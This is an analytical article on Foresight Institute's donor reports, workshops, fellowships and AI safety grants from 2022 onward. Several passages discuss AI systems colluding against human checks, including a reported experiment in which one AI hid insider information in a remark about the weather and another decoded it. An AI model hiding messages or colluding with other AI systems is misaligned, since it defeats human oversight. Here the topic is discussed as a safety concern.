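# Foresight Institute's annual reports on its AI safety, neurotechnology and nanotechnology programs

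## The institute and the reports it publishes

Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that supports early work in nanotechnology, neurotechnology, AI safety and a few related fields. It makes grants, awards prizes, and runs seminars, workshops and a fellowship. Donors pay for most of this, and Foresight reports to them mainly through progress reports, which it also calls "progress updates". In these reports, it describes what it did in a period and what it plans next. Year-end posts and letters cover much of the same material. Its finances are reported in separate accounts, which an outside accountant has audited.

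### From nanotechnology to six programs

According to Foresight Institute's *About* page, Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the institute in 1986. Other histories add a third founder, James C. Bennett, who is still on the board. The founders wanted to promote nanotechnology and steer its development because they expected it to be powerful. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, a space-settlement group, because they wanted a smaller organization focused on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology remained the focus for a long time, and from 2005 to 2009 the organization was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute.

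The founding idea met serious opposition. In a 2003 exchange of letters with Drexler, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that the molecular assemblers Drexler proposed were physically impossible. Drexler defended them. US federal money for nanotechnology went largely to materials science and very small devices rather than the manufacturing that Foresight's founders had in mind. This history probably explains why the institute says on the cover of its *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) that it supports technologies "too ambitious for legacy funders to fund", a phrase it repeats with small changes in most of what it sends to donors. In a letter from late 2024, the institute wrote that scientists with new ideas often need no more than $10,000 to get started, and that neither universities nor companies are equipped to provide that in niche, interdisciplinary areas.

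By 2022 the institute had three established tracks: molecular nanotechnology, biotechnology (mostly research on aging) and computing, which it called "intelligent cooperation". That year it added neurotechnology and space. Foresight Institute's *2023 Q1 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) gives a one-line aim for each. Nanotechnology is for better materials, biotechnology for longer healthy lives, neurotechnology for better human cognition and experience, computing for secure cooperation between people and AI, and space for exploration. A sixth program, Existential Hope, publicizes optimistic scenarios for the future through a podcast, a website and events.

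All six areas still appear in the site menu on Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page from September 2026, but nanotechnology, which was first in 2023, is now fourth, and "Secure AI" is first. Menu order is weak evidence of priorities, and the grants and accounts are much better evidence. Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) describes the organization in two different ways in consecutive paragraphs. The first lists fields including nanotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, space and AI. The second, which looks like older text that nobody removed, says the institute focuses on nanotechnology, longevity and computer science.

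Foresight has a small staff. In its 2022 report, it describes growing from three core employees to eight, with four more researchers on a mapping project. The *About* page listed 13 people in mid-2026, including two advisers, a part-time chief financial officer and an interim communications manager. Payroll and benefits totaled about $841,000 in 2024. Allison Duettmann joined in 2015 and was president and CEO until October 2026, according to the institute's *Allison Duettmann* page, so she was in charge when it published its 2022 and 2023 reports and its 2024 accounts. She now sits on the board.

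### Three fields in plain words

The word "nanotechnology" usually covers any material or device with very small features. Molecular nanotechnology is a narrower and more ambitious proposal to build materials and machines by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Foresight's September 2023 workshop on the subject aimed for reprogrammable tools that could make individually chosen chemical bonds in large numbers. Nobody has such tools yet, so most of the research is on possible parts for them. These include DNA origami, in which chemists design DNA strands that fold themselves into a chosen shape, and molecular motors, which are molecules that keep moving as long as light or a chemical fuel supplies energy.

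Neurotechnology means tools that read, alter or imitate brain activity. A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals between a brain and a computer. Whole brain emulation (WBE) would run a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist who gave a Foresight seminar on the subject in 2023, used a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, as the test case. He explained that to simulate even this worm's nervous system, researchers need both a parts list and a description of what each neuron does.

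AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm as they become more capable. Foresight works in a few areas of this large field. One is what it calls secure AI, which uses computer security and cryptography to protect AI systems and the systems around them. Secure AI deals with problems such as backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker change how a model behaves. Another area is cooperative AI, which studies how to get many AI systems and people to work together without collusion, deception or conflict. This research matters most in a multipolar scenario, a future with many powerful AI systems and owners instead of a single dominant one.

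Foresight's AI safety and neurotechnology programs overlap because the institute supports brain emulation partly as a route to AI safety, in the hope that software modeled on human brains would share human aims. Nanotechnology has no such direct link and is connected to the other two fields mainly because the same institute supports it.

### What the institute offers

Seminars cost Foresight less than its other activities. Each of the five technical fields has a monthly online group, which people apply to join. Members hear a researcher present new work, and they meet possible collaborators and funders. Foresight posts a recording and a written summary of each session, except for those that are off the record.

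The two-day, in-person workshops usually bring together 30 to 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders. After opening talks, participants split into working groups and draft project proposals. The best proposals win a small sum to keep the group going. At two of the 2023 workshops, the awards totaled $6,000 for three groups, which might pay for some travel and a little equipment but not for a research project. Foresight Institute also invited the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to its workshops in a 2023 post on a forum for the movement. It thought mainstream scientists had not yet taken up the movement's ideas about developing technology safely.

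According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight June Newsletter*, a Foresight Fellowship lasts one year, and fellows keep their existing jobs. They get individual mentoring, career advice, introductions to funders and paid travel to events. In 2022 the institute also arranged its first J-1 visa, which lets a foreign researcher come to the United States on an exchange program. Fellows do not automatically get research money. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers follow AI safety, Foresight Institute (2023) wrote that it would like to offer fellows small seed grants itself instead of matching them with outside funders.

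Foresight's prizes bring recognition and usually a modest amount of cash. The oldest, the annual Feynman Prize, rewards achievements in molecular nanotechnology and was worth $5,000 in 2023. (Foresight's documents give both 1992 and 1993 as its first year.) The Norm Hardy Prize, new in 2023, offered $10,000 for a short essay on making secure computer systems easy to use. Foresight has also worked with partners on a prize for neglected ideas in aging research and on a contest for student teams that build self-landing rockets, with prizes starting at $15,000.

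A technology tree is a map of a field that shows its goals, the obstacles in the way and the groups working on them. A young chemist could use the nanotechnology tree to find an unsolved problem, and a donor could use it to find a lab worth supporting. By the time of the 2022 report, Foresight had also launched a first round of bounties for outstanding challenges, and in late 2023 it was planning interactive versions of the trees.

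Foresight added grants last, in August 2023, and at first only for AI safety. Each grant funds a particular project, including researchers' time and computing power, which the other instruments mostly don't cover. The AI Nodes, Foresight's two later hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, also provide computing power, along with office space.

Some of these activities are also offered as benefits to donors. In a November 2023 brochure, Foresight Institute (2023) offered a place in a seminar group for $240 a year. For $10,000, a donor could also attend the workshops and join a private group on extending one's own lifespan. For $30,000, a donor could meet regularly with the core team to help design the program. So some readers of the progress reports probably know the activities at first hand.

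### The documents

Foresight published its 2022 report in October of that year, as a slide deck covering the year so far and plans for the next. In 2023 it switched to quarterly updates. The first has "Donor Report" on its cover, and the second and third are both titled *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). All three share most of their introduction, and the new material is in the later pages. Foresight also sent the third update to newsletter subscribers in an October mailing, *AI for Climate and Nature Workshop with Bezos Earth Fund*.

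At the end of 2023, the institute published shorter appeals. Foresight Institute (2023) is an email for Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, when American charities ask for gifts. It links to an in-depth write-up and a shorter report, apparently the LessWrong post and the November brochure. *Advancing Our Mission in 2024*, a newsletter from the same season, describes what new gifts would pay for. A year later, in *Your Year-End Gift Gets Doubled* (2024), the institute announced an offer to match donations up to $45,000.

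| Document | Date | Length | Audience | Financial figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 progress report | October 2022 | About 34 slides | Donors | A prize fund, but no accounts |
| First-quarter update | April 2023 | About 14 slides | Donors | None |
| Second-quarter update | August 2023 | 23 pages | Donors | Small awards and prizes |
| Third-quarter update | October 2023 | 28 pages | Donors and newsletter readers | Two grants and some prizes |
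| Donor brochure | November 2023 | 16 pages | Possible donors | Donation tiers and a target for grants |
| LessWrong post | Late 2023 | Roughly 1,600 words | Forum readers and possible funders | A grant budget and a prize |
| Year-end letters | Late 2023 and late 2024 | One email each | Newsletter readers and donors | In 2024, a grant total and a matching offer |
| Audited accounts for 2024 | Ready October 2025, posted March 2026 | 13 pages | Anyone who wants to check the finances | Full |

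All four progress reports open by thanking donors and end by asking for donations. The closing appeals are almost identical. Each mentions the state of the global economy and an "unpredictable budget", and tells readers that their gift matters a lot this year. In the first two updates of 2023, Foresight also describes itself on the same page as "in great shape". None of the reports gives Foresight's income, spending or shortfall.

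The audited accounts follow standard US accounting rules and divide spending among programs, management and fundraising. They also separate out donor-restricted funds, which are gifts that Foresight may spend only on the purpose the donor named. They show that the institute received some money from events and investments, although the LessWrong post gives the impression that donations are its only source. The accounts don't list grants or fellows, and they cover 2024, whereas the detailed progress reports cover 2022 and 2023. Readers therefore can't work out from these documents what, say, a 2023 workshop cost.

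### Outputs and outcomes

An output is what a program did, such as the grants it made or the people it hosted, while an outcome is what changed because of the program. Suppose Foresight holds a two-day workshop for fifty chemists. The workshop and the proposals the chemists draft there are outputs. If two of the chemists later build a molecular motor that they would not have built otherwise, the motor is an outcome.

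The institute can easily count its own outputs, but to establish an outcome, someone has to follow the participants for months or years and then judge what they would have done without the workshop. Foresight does ask about outcomes. Its *About* page links to a feedback form, next to the tax return and the audit, where people can say whether its work made a difference for them. However, the people most likely to fill in the form are probably the ones who would answer yes.

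## The 2022 report, before the AI safety grants

Foresight's 2022 report has two parts. "Advancing Technological Progress" covers seminars, workshops, fellowships and prizes, and "Beneficial Futures" covers the technology trees, the Existential Hope project and a book, *Gaming the Future*. Foresight concedes in the introduction that the distinction is "somewhat artificial".

Foresight ran five tracks that year and covered AI in its computing track, "intelligent cooperation", along with cryptography and computer security. It had no separate AI track and no grant program for AI safety.

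Most of the figures in the report are about growth. Foresight hired more staff and supported 40 fellows, twice as many as in 2021, and it already had more than 150 applications for 2023. More than 20 people a week were applying to join its groups. Its YouTube channel had passed 14,000 subscribers, up 21%, and its Twitter following had grown by 49%, though the report doesn't give the number of followers. Foresight also resumed in-person workshops, with one on longevity, one on molecular machines and one on cryptography, security and AI.

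### The molecular machines workshop

About 60 people met in San Francisco on July 10 and 11, 2022. Foresight had invited software designers as well as chemists and physicists, because it thought better design tools could speed up much of the field. Benjamin Reinhardt, one of the chairs, told the group that most molecular machines were still simple, isolated tools. Few researchers proposed combining them, probably because systems with many parts are extremely hard to design.

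A talk by Erik Benson of Oxford shows how early the work was. Benson had built a flat printer from DNA origami, with rails, a print head and a sheet to print on. The head moved and wrote a pattern, which Benson could see by fluorescence. But the structure was quite soft, so the next step was to simulate stiffer designs.

Participants voted on the workshop's proposals with "Feynman dollars". According to Duettmann and King (2022), in *Designing Molecular Machines Workshop*, the winning plan was to switch blood clotting on and off at a chosen spot in the body with tiny machines that respond to magnetic fields. Doctors now mostly give blood thinners that act on the whole body and can cause bleeding. The team asked for $1 million and two years to show that the idea worked outside a living body, and expected animal tests to take at least five years. It also estimated that the method could prevent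 more than a million American deaths a year, about a third of all deaths in the country, which is hard to believe of a treatment at the proposal stage.

The progress report names different "top proposals":

- a universal constructor, which would build many kinds of polymer to order, much as a cell's ribosome builds proteins
- a platform for manufacturing in three dimensions at the nanoscale
- programmable protein-like molecules

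The first two didn't place in the vote. Duettmann and King don't list the third as a proposal, though it resembles a talk by the chemist Christian Schafmeister. Perhaps the staff picked the projects they found most interesting, but a donor who read only the progress report would not learn which ideas the invited experts had ranked highest.

The 2022 report also omits the projects' expected costs. The platform team wanted $10 million over four years. Drexler's group, which already had funding, thought it could build a first version of its molecular design software for $200,000 to $300,000. The workshop's award was too small to cover such sums, so the teams without funding had to find it elsewhere.

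### The cryptography, security and AI workshop

Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist at the software company Agoric, chaired the computing track's workshop on October 4 and 5. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) lists more than 60 participants. The largest group came from cryptocurrency and blockchain organizations, while one person came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

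Only a few of the 18 talks were mainly about AI. Juan Benet of Filecoin, a data-storage network, argued that cryptocurrency tools could change incentives and draw large unused resources into projects for the common good. Remco Bloemen explained how Worldcoin scans people's eyes to check that each account belongs to a different real person. Amanda Ngo demonstrated Elicit, a research assistant that breaks a task into simple questions for a language model.

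Miller's talk was closer to AI safety. Miller said that people solve large problems by cooperating through institutions, but that those institutions depend on very insecure computer systems. The need for human effort had so far limited attackers, and AI was starting to remove that limit.

The working groups produced seven proposals. One team wanted to let many parties train AI models together without revealing their data or the models. Another wanted to set up a trust to share the profits if an AI company became extremely rich, and estimated that the legal work would cost about $100,000 if lawyers donated their time. A third team, which included Miller and Duettmann, proposed the Norm Hardy Prize, arguing that people can't meaningfully consent to what a computer does if they don't understand what they are agreeing to.

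The workshop was about the systems around AI. None of the seven dealt with how to make an AI model reliably pursue the aims its developers intended, a central problem in AI safety research. Foresight has since relabeled the event, which its *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop* page now lists under "Secure AI".

### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

Foresight released *Gaming the Future*, by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, in 2022. The book explains the thinking behind this track. In an updated version on LessWrong, Duettmann (2024) recommends the book as context for Foresight's AI grants.

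Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW* proposes voluntary interaction as a rule that doesn't require anyone to settle disagreements about values. People want different things, and future AI systems may want things that seem very strange to people. People mostly agree to a deal when they expect to gain from it, so a society that relies on voluntary deals should tend toward changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off, each by their own standards. Economists call such changes Pareto improvements.

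Cryptography offers a way to make and keep these deals. A smart contract, for example, is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, even between strangers in different countries. In the progress report, Foresight goes further and describes cryptography as a tool to use "over the outdated tool of law". It argues that cryptographic tools can be copied, automated and used across borders, and that people can trust that they can't be bribed.

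The overview also warns that new technologies will make mass killing easier, and that governments may respond by concentrating force and surveillance in their own hands. It favors having many parties monitor one another, with cryptography to protect privacy, and calls for computers that are secure from the start. One of its examples is seL4, a small operating-system core whose security it describes as provable. Defense is the least developed part of the case, at least in the overview. A smart contract can hold back a payment until the work arrives, but it can't stop someone who never signed it from releasing a virus. Monitoring would have to prevent that, and the overview admits that such systems "are hard to envision".

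Foresight Institute's AI chapter, *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, applies the same reasoning to a single AI that dominates the world. It describes two dangers. A government that believes a rival will soon have such an AI has a reason to attack first, even if the AI is impossible to build. And if someone does build it, everyone's future depends on whether its goals are good. The chapter favors a multipolar scenario in which many specialized AI systems and people keep each other in check.

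They suggest some tools for this, such as homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on data without decrypting it. One company could use it to train its model on another's data without seeing the data or revealing the model. They acknowledge that this is still far too expensive to do on a large scale.

They use the US Constitution as their main model for checks and balances. This fits badly with the line about law being outdated, since a constitution is law. The book's position seems more moderate than the progress report's summary of it, because in the overview they warn against state power that lacks checks and balances.

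### A criticism and a partial reply

Peter McCluskey makes the best objection in *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a 2022 post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He argues that the US Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AI systems will probably have better tools for cooperating than people do. They might exchange complex concepts directly instead of reducing them to words, or read each other's code before making a deal. They could then keep one another in check but still act toward humans like an unchecked government.

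McCluskey compares the human position to that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and even pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats can't influence that decision. A rule that all interactions must be voluntary would help cats, but it isn't clear why people would adopt it.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a stronger version of this view, in which powerful AI systems cooperate so closely that they act as one. McCluskey expects something between that and Foresight's optimism, and finds little advice in the book on preventing collusion. Drexler offers more, such as having AI systems with different goals criticize each other's answers, and giving each system no memory of earlier tasks and only the information it needs. McCluskey gives such ideas a 50% chance of buying enough time to find a more stable solution, but doubts that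 ordinary developers would bother with them unless many people were worried about collusion.

Foresight doesn't seem to have answered the post directly, but parts of the AI chapter are relevant to it. Foresight has revised the online text since 2022, so some of these passages may be newer than the criticism. The chapter now describes an experiment in which one AI hid insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, and a second AI decoded it. It also warns that AI systems able to verify each other's code might "out-cooperate" humans. It offers no complete solution and says that society may have to "grow into" one.

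They also give reasons why AI systems might go on dealing with people. They argue that humans have treated animals terribly because there were no voluntary arrangements between species, whereas people can still set boundaries for the AI systems they build. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than humans at everything could gain by specializing and trading with them.

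That principle explains why trade can benefit both sides, but not why the stronger side would trade for something it could take. It also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The reply therefore depends on the boundaries holding, which McCluskey doubts.

In a comment on *2. Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), one of the updated chapters, Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that voluntary contracts with decentralized enforcement might be humanity's best hope. Helm-Burger saw speed as the weak point, because a huge number of very different people would have to adopt the system in time.

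### How Foresight presents its results

The report lists far more outputs than outcomes, and many of its most impressive items are the fellows' achievements. Liang Feng, a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, discovered a chemical concept called mechanisorption and made a Forbes list of people under 30. Joshua Tan's Metagovernance Project won a million-dollar grant from the National Science Foundation. The chemist Lee Cronin appeared on Lex Fridman's popular podcast.

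The fellows did much of this work in their own jobs, with other institutions' money and laboratories. Foresight picks fellows because they are promising, so many would probably have done well without its help. Foresight doesn't claim to have caused their successes, but it also doesn't explain what it contributed to each one.

Foresight lists three items as media coverage of *Gaming the Future*: an article in Fintech News, a summit where the authors spoke, and a workshop that Foresight itself ran. Protocol Labs hosted the summit, and its founder, Juan Benet, praises the book on the book's web page. This is evidence that people already close to Foresight liked the book, but not that it had reached many others.

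The report mentions money mainly in its section on prizes. It lists "up to $300k in contributions" from 6,800 contributors for the Longevity Prize, which Foresight started with two partners, but does not show how much of this came through Foresight.

Foresight's role is easier to see in a few cases. Its first J-1 visa went to a fellow, Isaak Freeman, who was hosting a conference in the Bay Area. After research on the extracellular matrix, the material that surrounds cells, won the vote at the longevity workshop, three people began planning another workshop on that subject. One was Aaron King, Foresight's research director, so the plan is only modest evidence of wider influence.

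Foresight credits its "unprecedented growth" in 2022 partly to increased funding. But the report gives neither income nor spending, so readers can't tell how large the increase was or which programs it paid for. The report also doesn't list Foresight's plans for 2022, so readers can't check whether Foresight carried them out.

### Plans for 2023

The plans are fairly specific. In a year-end newsletter, Foresight Institute (2022) added dates and chairs for most of the events:

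| Planned date in 2023 | Event | Chair | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Existential Hope Day | Not given | San Francisco |
| April 17–18 | Longevity workshop | Sonia Arrison | San Francisco |
| May 22–23 | Whole brain emulation workshop | Anders Sandberg | United Kingdom |
| June 4–5 | Space technology workshop | Creon Levit | San Francisco |
| July 10–11 | Cryptography, security and AI workshop | Mark S. Miller | San Francisco |
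| September 11–12 | Molecular systems workshop | Ben Reinhardt and Adam Marblestone | San Francisco |
| November and December | Vision Weekends, the annual community gatherings | Not given | France and San Francisco |

The brain emulation workshop's task was to rewrite an existing roadmap for the field. Foresight also wanted to pay for existential risk researchers, who study threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, to attend its technical workshops.

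Foresight planned to open the fellowship to neurotechnology and space, help more fellows with visas, and ask fellows to take an oath to develop technology beneficially. The technology trees would show risks as well as goals, and the public would eventually be able to add to them and fund parts of them. It also planned to launch the Norm Hardy Prize, publish *Gaming the Future* in e-book, audiobook and print editions, and continue working on a book about existential hope.

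Foresight proposed giving fellows research grants or seed funding directly, and had five promising applicants for this. The proposal was the closest its plans came to a grant program for AI safety. Foresight also hoped to set up its own community fund, possibly as a DAO, an organization that its members run through software on a blockchain. It warned that it might not carry out all its plans.

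## The 2023 reports and the first AI safety grants

At the end of 2022, Foresight hoped to give small research grants to its own fellows. In August 2023, it instead launched an AI safety grant program with open applications.

Foresight Institute doesn't mention a grant program in its second-quarter update. AI comes up in a few seminars, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an introduction to cooperative AI by Lewis Hammond. On the last page, Foresight also mentions Duettmann's LessWrong posts on why AI safety still neglects security and cryptography. In the third-quarter update, Foresight puts the AI safety grants first, ahead of the seminars, workshops and fellowship. In its late-2023 LessWrong post, Foresight Institute (2023) names them first among the programs that need more money.

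The audience probably explains some of this, since LessWrong readers care a lot about AI safety. Foresight Institute's *Fund the science of the future* (2023), the November brochure for donors in general, puts the grants after the events and the fellowship. The rest of the program also changed less than the order suggests. None of the ten seminars highlighted in the third-quarter update was directly about AI safety.

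### The three grant areas

Foresight Institute announced on a forum that it expected to give out $1 million to $1.2 million a year. Most of this came from a single recurring donation of about $1 million a year, according to its later appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. The grant program covers three areas that Foresight thought other funders might be overlooking.

The first is neurotechnology for AI safety, which includes brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation and "lo-fi" uploading, which is a cheaper way to imitate a brain by training a model on recordings of behavior. One example is filming a laboratory mouse for most of its life and training a model of it on the video.

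The second area is AI security. Foresight reasoned, much as in *Gaming the Future*, that people can cooperate with AI systems, and AI developers with one another, only if the computers they all depend on are secure. Foresight also wanted methods for checking an AI system without exposing private information. With such a method, a company could let an outsider test its model without handing it over.

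Multipolar AI, the third area, is mostly research on cooperative AI. Even if each system is fairly safe alone, several might collude, and an AI agent that negotiates for someone might not act in that person's interest. *Safe multi agent scenarios*, a later Foresight Institute page on these grants, adds that such interactions can produce behavior that is hard to predict or control. The institute wanted to fund simulations and game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to find arrangements that benefit everyone.

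Foresight also invited proposals that examined why an area might not be worth funding. In the Manifund appeal, it names two likely ways for the program to fail. The projects might be worse than expected, or the three areas might matter so little for AI safety that even successful projects would do little good.

### Brain emulation as a safety measure

The neurotechnology area depends on the most speculative argument of the three. Foresight discussed it with thirty researchers at a workshop near Oxford on May 22 and 23, 2023. Duettmann chaired the workshop with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the field's 2008 roadmap.

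Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) argues that emulating human brains in software could help make advanced AI safer. AI developers don't know how to give a machine human values reliably, but an emulation might already have them because it would copy the brain that produces them. Researchers used to assume that emulation was a long way off, but a large, concentrated effort might achieve it sooner. Software minds with human values could then help to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, or at least give humans an advantage over it. This is an example of differential technology development, the practice of speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones.

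The main objection is that the neuroscience needed for emulation might help AI developers first. They could use a discovery about how the brain learns in an ordinary AI system within months, long before anyone had a working emulation. The program would then hasten the danger it was meant to reduce. Foresight acknowledges this concern and says researchers never reached a consensus on it.

Foresight replies that many people now think AGI will come soon anyway, so it may be worth trying to have human-like software ready in time. It attaches three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and the effort must not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

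The reply gives a reason to want emulation sooner, but it doesn't rule out AI developers benefiting first. Short timelines may even strengthen the objection, because an unfinished theory of the brain could help people build AI before any emulation is complete enough to protect anyone. Lo-fi uploading partly avoids this problem because it needs less neuroscience. But a model trained on someone's behavior might only imitate that person, so there is less reason to trust its values.

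The speakers also disagreed about what is feasible. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, thought that someone could upload a human brain within five years and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Barry Bentley was much more cautious about what such a scan would capture. In the worm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated, which suggests that neurons also influence one another in other ways. A group that wanted to include these other signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells expected a complete model to take 50 years.

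Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Even on McIntyre's schedule, emulation would arrive at about the same time as dangerous AI. Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would also have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

Human values might not make emulations safe for everyone, either. In his talk, the economist Robin Hanson described an economy of emulations that run much faster than people and are mostly copies of the most productive humans. Such a group would have enormous power over everyone else, and humans have often misused much less power.

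Participants voted on project proposals, and three groups shared $6,000:

| Award | Project | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Compare methods for imaging neurons and synapses | A follow-up workshop to write the report |
| $2,000 | Emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that it keeps a memory | Time to write a full experimental plan and seek funding |
| $1,000 | Find brain-computer interfaces that could help with AI alignment | A technology tree of the subject |

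The second group thought its project would cost between $550,000 and just under $1 million, so its award was well under 1% of what it needed. The new grants could at least pay a person for several months.

### The applications and the budget

By the third-quarter update, the program had received more than 50 applications and approved two grants. In the LessWrong post, three months after the launch, Foresight reported more than 80 applications and three grants, but didn't name the third recipient. It considered fifteen applicants worth funding, more than it could afford with its $1 million budget.

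The first two grants, of $52,682 and $70,000, averaged $61,341. Fifteen grants of that size would cost about $920,000, which is within the budget, so the shortfall implies that other applicants wanted larger sums. Fifteen grants would exceed the budget if they averaged more than about $66,700, which is less than the second grant. It is also unclear whether the fifteen include the three who already had grants. If they don't, eighteen grants at the earlier average would cost about $1.1 million.

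The Manifund appeal supports the explanation that requests were larger. By then Foresight Institute had twelve more applicants it wanted to fund but couldn't. They had asked for a total of between $890,000 and $3.1 million, or roughly $74,000 to $258,000 each on average. Foresight had also often given successful applicants only the minimum they asked for. The shortage was therefore probably real, though readers of the LessWrong post couldn't check this. The two grants with published amounts had used about 12% of a year's budget.

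### What the first two grants produced

The $52,682 grant went to Aintelope, a project that models human emotions to study how groups of AI agents form values. According to a status report by Aintelope, volunteers did all the work until September 2023, and many had full-time jobs and families. Foresight's grant supported two members, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, from then until February 2024. If they received all of it, they averaged about $4,400 a month each.

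The clearest result is a set of tests for AI agents. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents nine small simulated grid worlds in which agents look for food, water or coins. In several of the worlds, an agent loses points for eating too much as well as too little, much as an animal has to keep its body within healthy limits, whereas many existing tests simply reward an agent for getting more of something. Other worlds test whether the agent lets food grow back or lets another agent eat.

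Most of the agents collected food well when there was no limit on it. In the November 2025 version of the work, however, they did badly when they had to stop eating at the right time. An agent that followed handwritten rules scored about 8 on this test, while all the others, including one that moved at random, scored between about −73 and −93. The random agent did best on the test of preserving the food supply, apparently because it took so long to find any food. Pihlakas also saw some learning agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, which would be worrying in a system that people used for a long time.

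This is better evidence of an outcome than most of the fellows' achievements in the 2022 report, because Foresight paid specific people for specific months and Pihlakas credits it with supporting "intermediate phases" of the project. But the Long-Term Future Fund also supported those phases, and the latest version appeared 21 months after the Foresight funding ended. Pyykkö was a co-author of the first four versions and moved to the acknowledgments in the fifth. Pihlakas says they agreed on this because the scope of the work had changed.

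The $70,000 grant paid for computing power and one researcher, Keenan Pepper, to work on Embedded Agency Playgrounds. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that traditional theories treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A chess program fits this picture, since nothing that happens on the board can change the program. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its own actions or something else in that world might change how it works.

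Pepper, a software engineer at Salesforce, had proposed the idea in a talk at a Foresight workshop. According to Foresight Institute's *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research*, Pepper wanted to study such agents in a safe, simulated setting before anyone built a superintelligent one. Pepper was especially interested in games that an agent can win only by revealing its internal state to its opponent.

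One concrete goal was to reproduce the results of an earlier paper, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The paper described programs that can read each other's code and cooperate if each can prove that the other will too. Those programs were handwritten in formal logic, and Pepper wanted to replace them with trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. The results could help address McCluskey's worry about AI systems that read each other's code.

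It is much harder to tell what this grant achieved. Foresight Institute lists the project among past work on its later page about multi-agent grants, but the description is still a proposal, in which Pepper explains what the research "could lead to". The page includes no findings and names no paper or software.

### The security and molecular workshops

The second workshop on cryptography, security and AI took place in San Francisco on July 10 and 11. AI was more prominent than in 2022. Speakers included Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Kipply Chen of Anthropic. Foresight invited 60 researchers, according to the third-quarter update, and 50 people attended, according to the brochure.

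Participants again produced seven proposals, covering hidden backdoors in AI models, secure personal AI assistants, safer hardware and ways to share alignment work openly without creating security problems. One group wanted to use cryptography to prevent AI systems from colluding, the problem on which McCluskey had found little advice in Foresight's book. The update lists these topics but not the proposals' costs or which ones won the vote.

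About 60 people took part in the molecular workshop on September 11 and 12. The workshop had no particular connection to AI and began with possible designs for a molecular 3D printer. Later speakers described existing molecular systems that could serve as parts for one. In the October update, Foresight promised a report with the project proposals within a few weeks, but in its November newsletter it presented reports on four other 2023 events and not on this one.

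### How the 2022 plans turned out

Foresight carried out most of the events it had planned for 2023:

| Plan | Situation by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Norm Hardy Prize | Open for entries, with two sponsors |
| Brain emulation workshop | Took place in May, but the new roadmap was unfinished |
| Space workshop | Took place, with about fifty people |
| Longevity, security and molecular workshops | Took place on the planned dates |
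| Fellowship places in neurotechnology and space | Filled |
| Seed grants for fellows | Foresight was still looking for money |
| Fellowship oath and community fund | No mention in the later two updates or the LessWrong post |

Neither of these updates reports on the space workshop, but the brochure confirms that Creon Levit of Planet Labs chaired it, as planned. Participants proposed a technology institute for Mars, fewer restrictions on launch sites and much cheaper assembly in orbit.

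Participants in the brain emulation workshop agreed that a new roadmap was needed and outlined its chapters. Foresight Institute aimed to publish the roadmap at the 2024 workshop.

Foresight had raised about $1 million a year for AI safety while its smaller plan for seed grants was on hold, perhaps because its main grant donor had restricted the gift to AI safety.

### The fellowship figures

Foresight's figures for the fellowship don't agree:

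| Document | Fellows in 2023 | Applications for 2024 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter update | More than 60 | Not given | Not given |
| Third-quarter update | More than 75 | "200% more" | Not given |
| November brochure | 76 | Not given | Not given |
| LessWrong post | 60 | Twice as many | 30% for 2023, 9% for 2024 |
| November newsletter | 78, and elsewhere "78+" | "Exploding" | 30% for 2024 |

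Foresight doesn't explain the differences. The figure of 60 may date from earlier in the year, or the higher counts may include people who joined late or the new group of fellows aged 13 to 21.

The 30% rate for 2024 is probably a mistake. If the 60 fellows for 2023 were 30% of applicants, about 200 people applied. Twice as many for 2024 would be 400, and accepting 30% of them would mean 120 fellows, but Foresight wrote in the LessWrong post that it had less capacity than before. A rate of 9% would give a more believable 36. The newsletter's sentence also closely resembles the post's sentence about 2023, so the writer may have changed the year and kept the percentage.

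The growth in applications is uncertain too. A 200% increase would triple the number of applications, but both the LessWrong post and the Giving Tuesday email from Foresight Institute (2023) describe a doubling. Someone may have written "200% more" and meant "200% of last year's number". The figures for the seminar groups differ even more. The LessWrong post reports that applications grew by 20%, while the brochure reports 200%.

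## Spending and grant calls from 2024 to 2026

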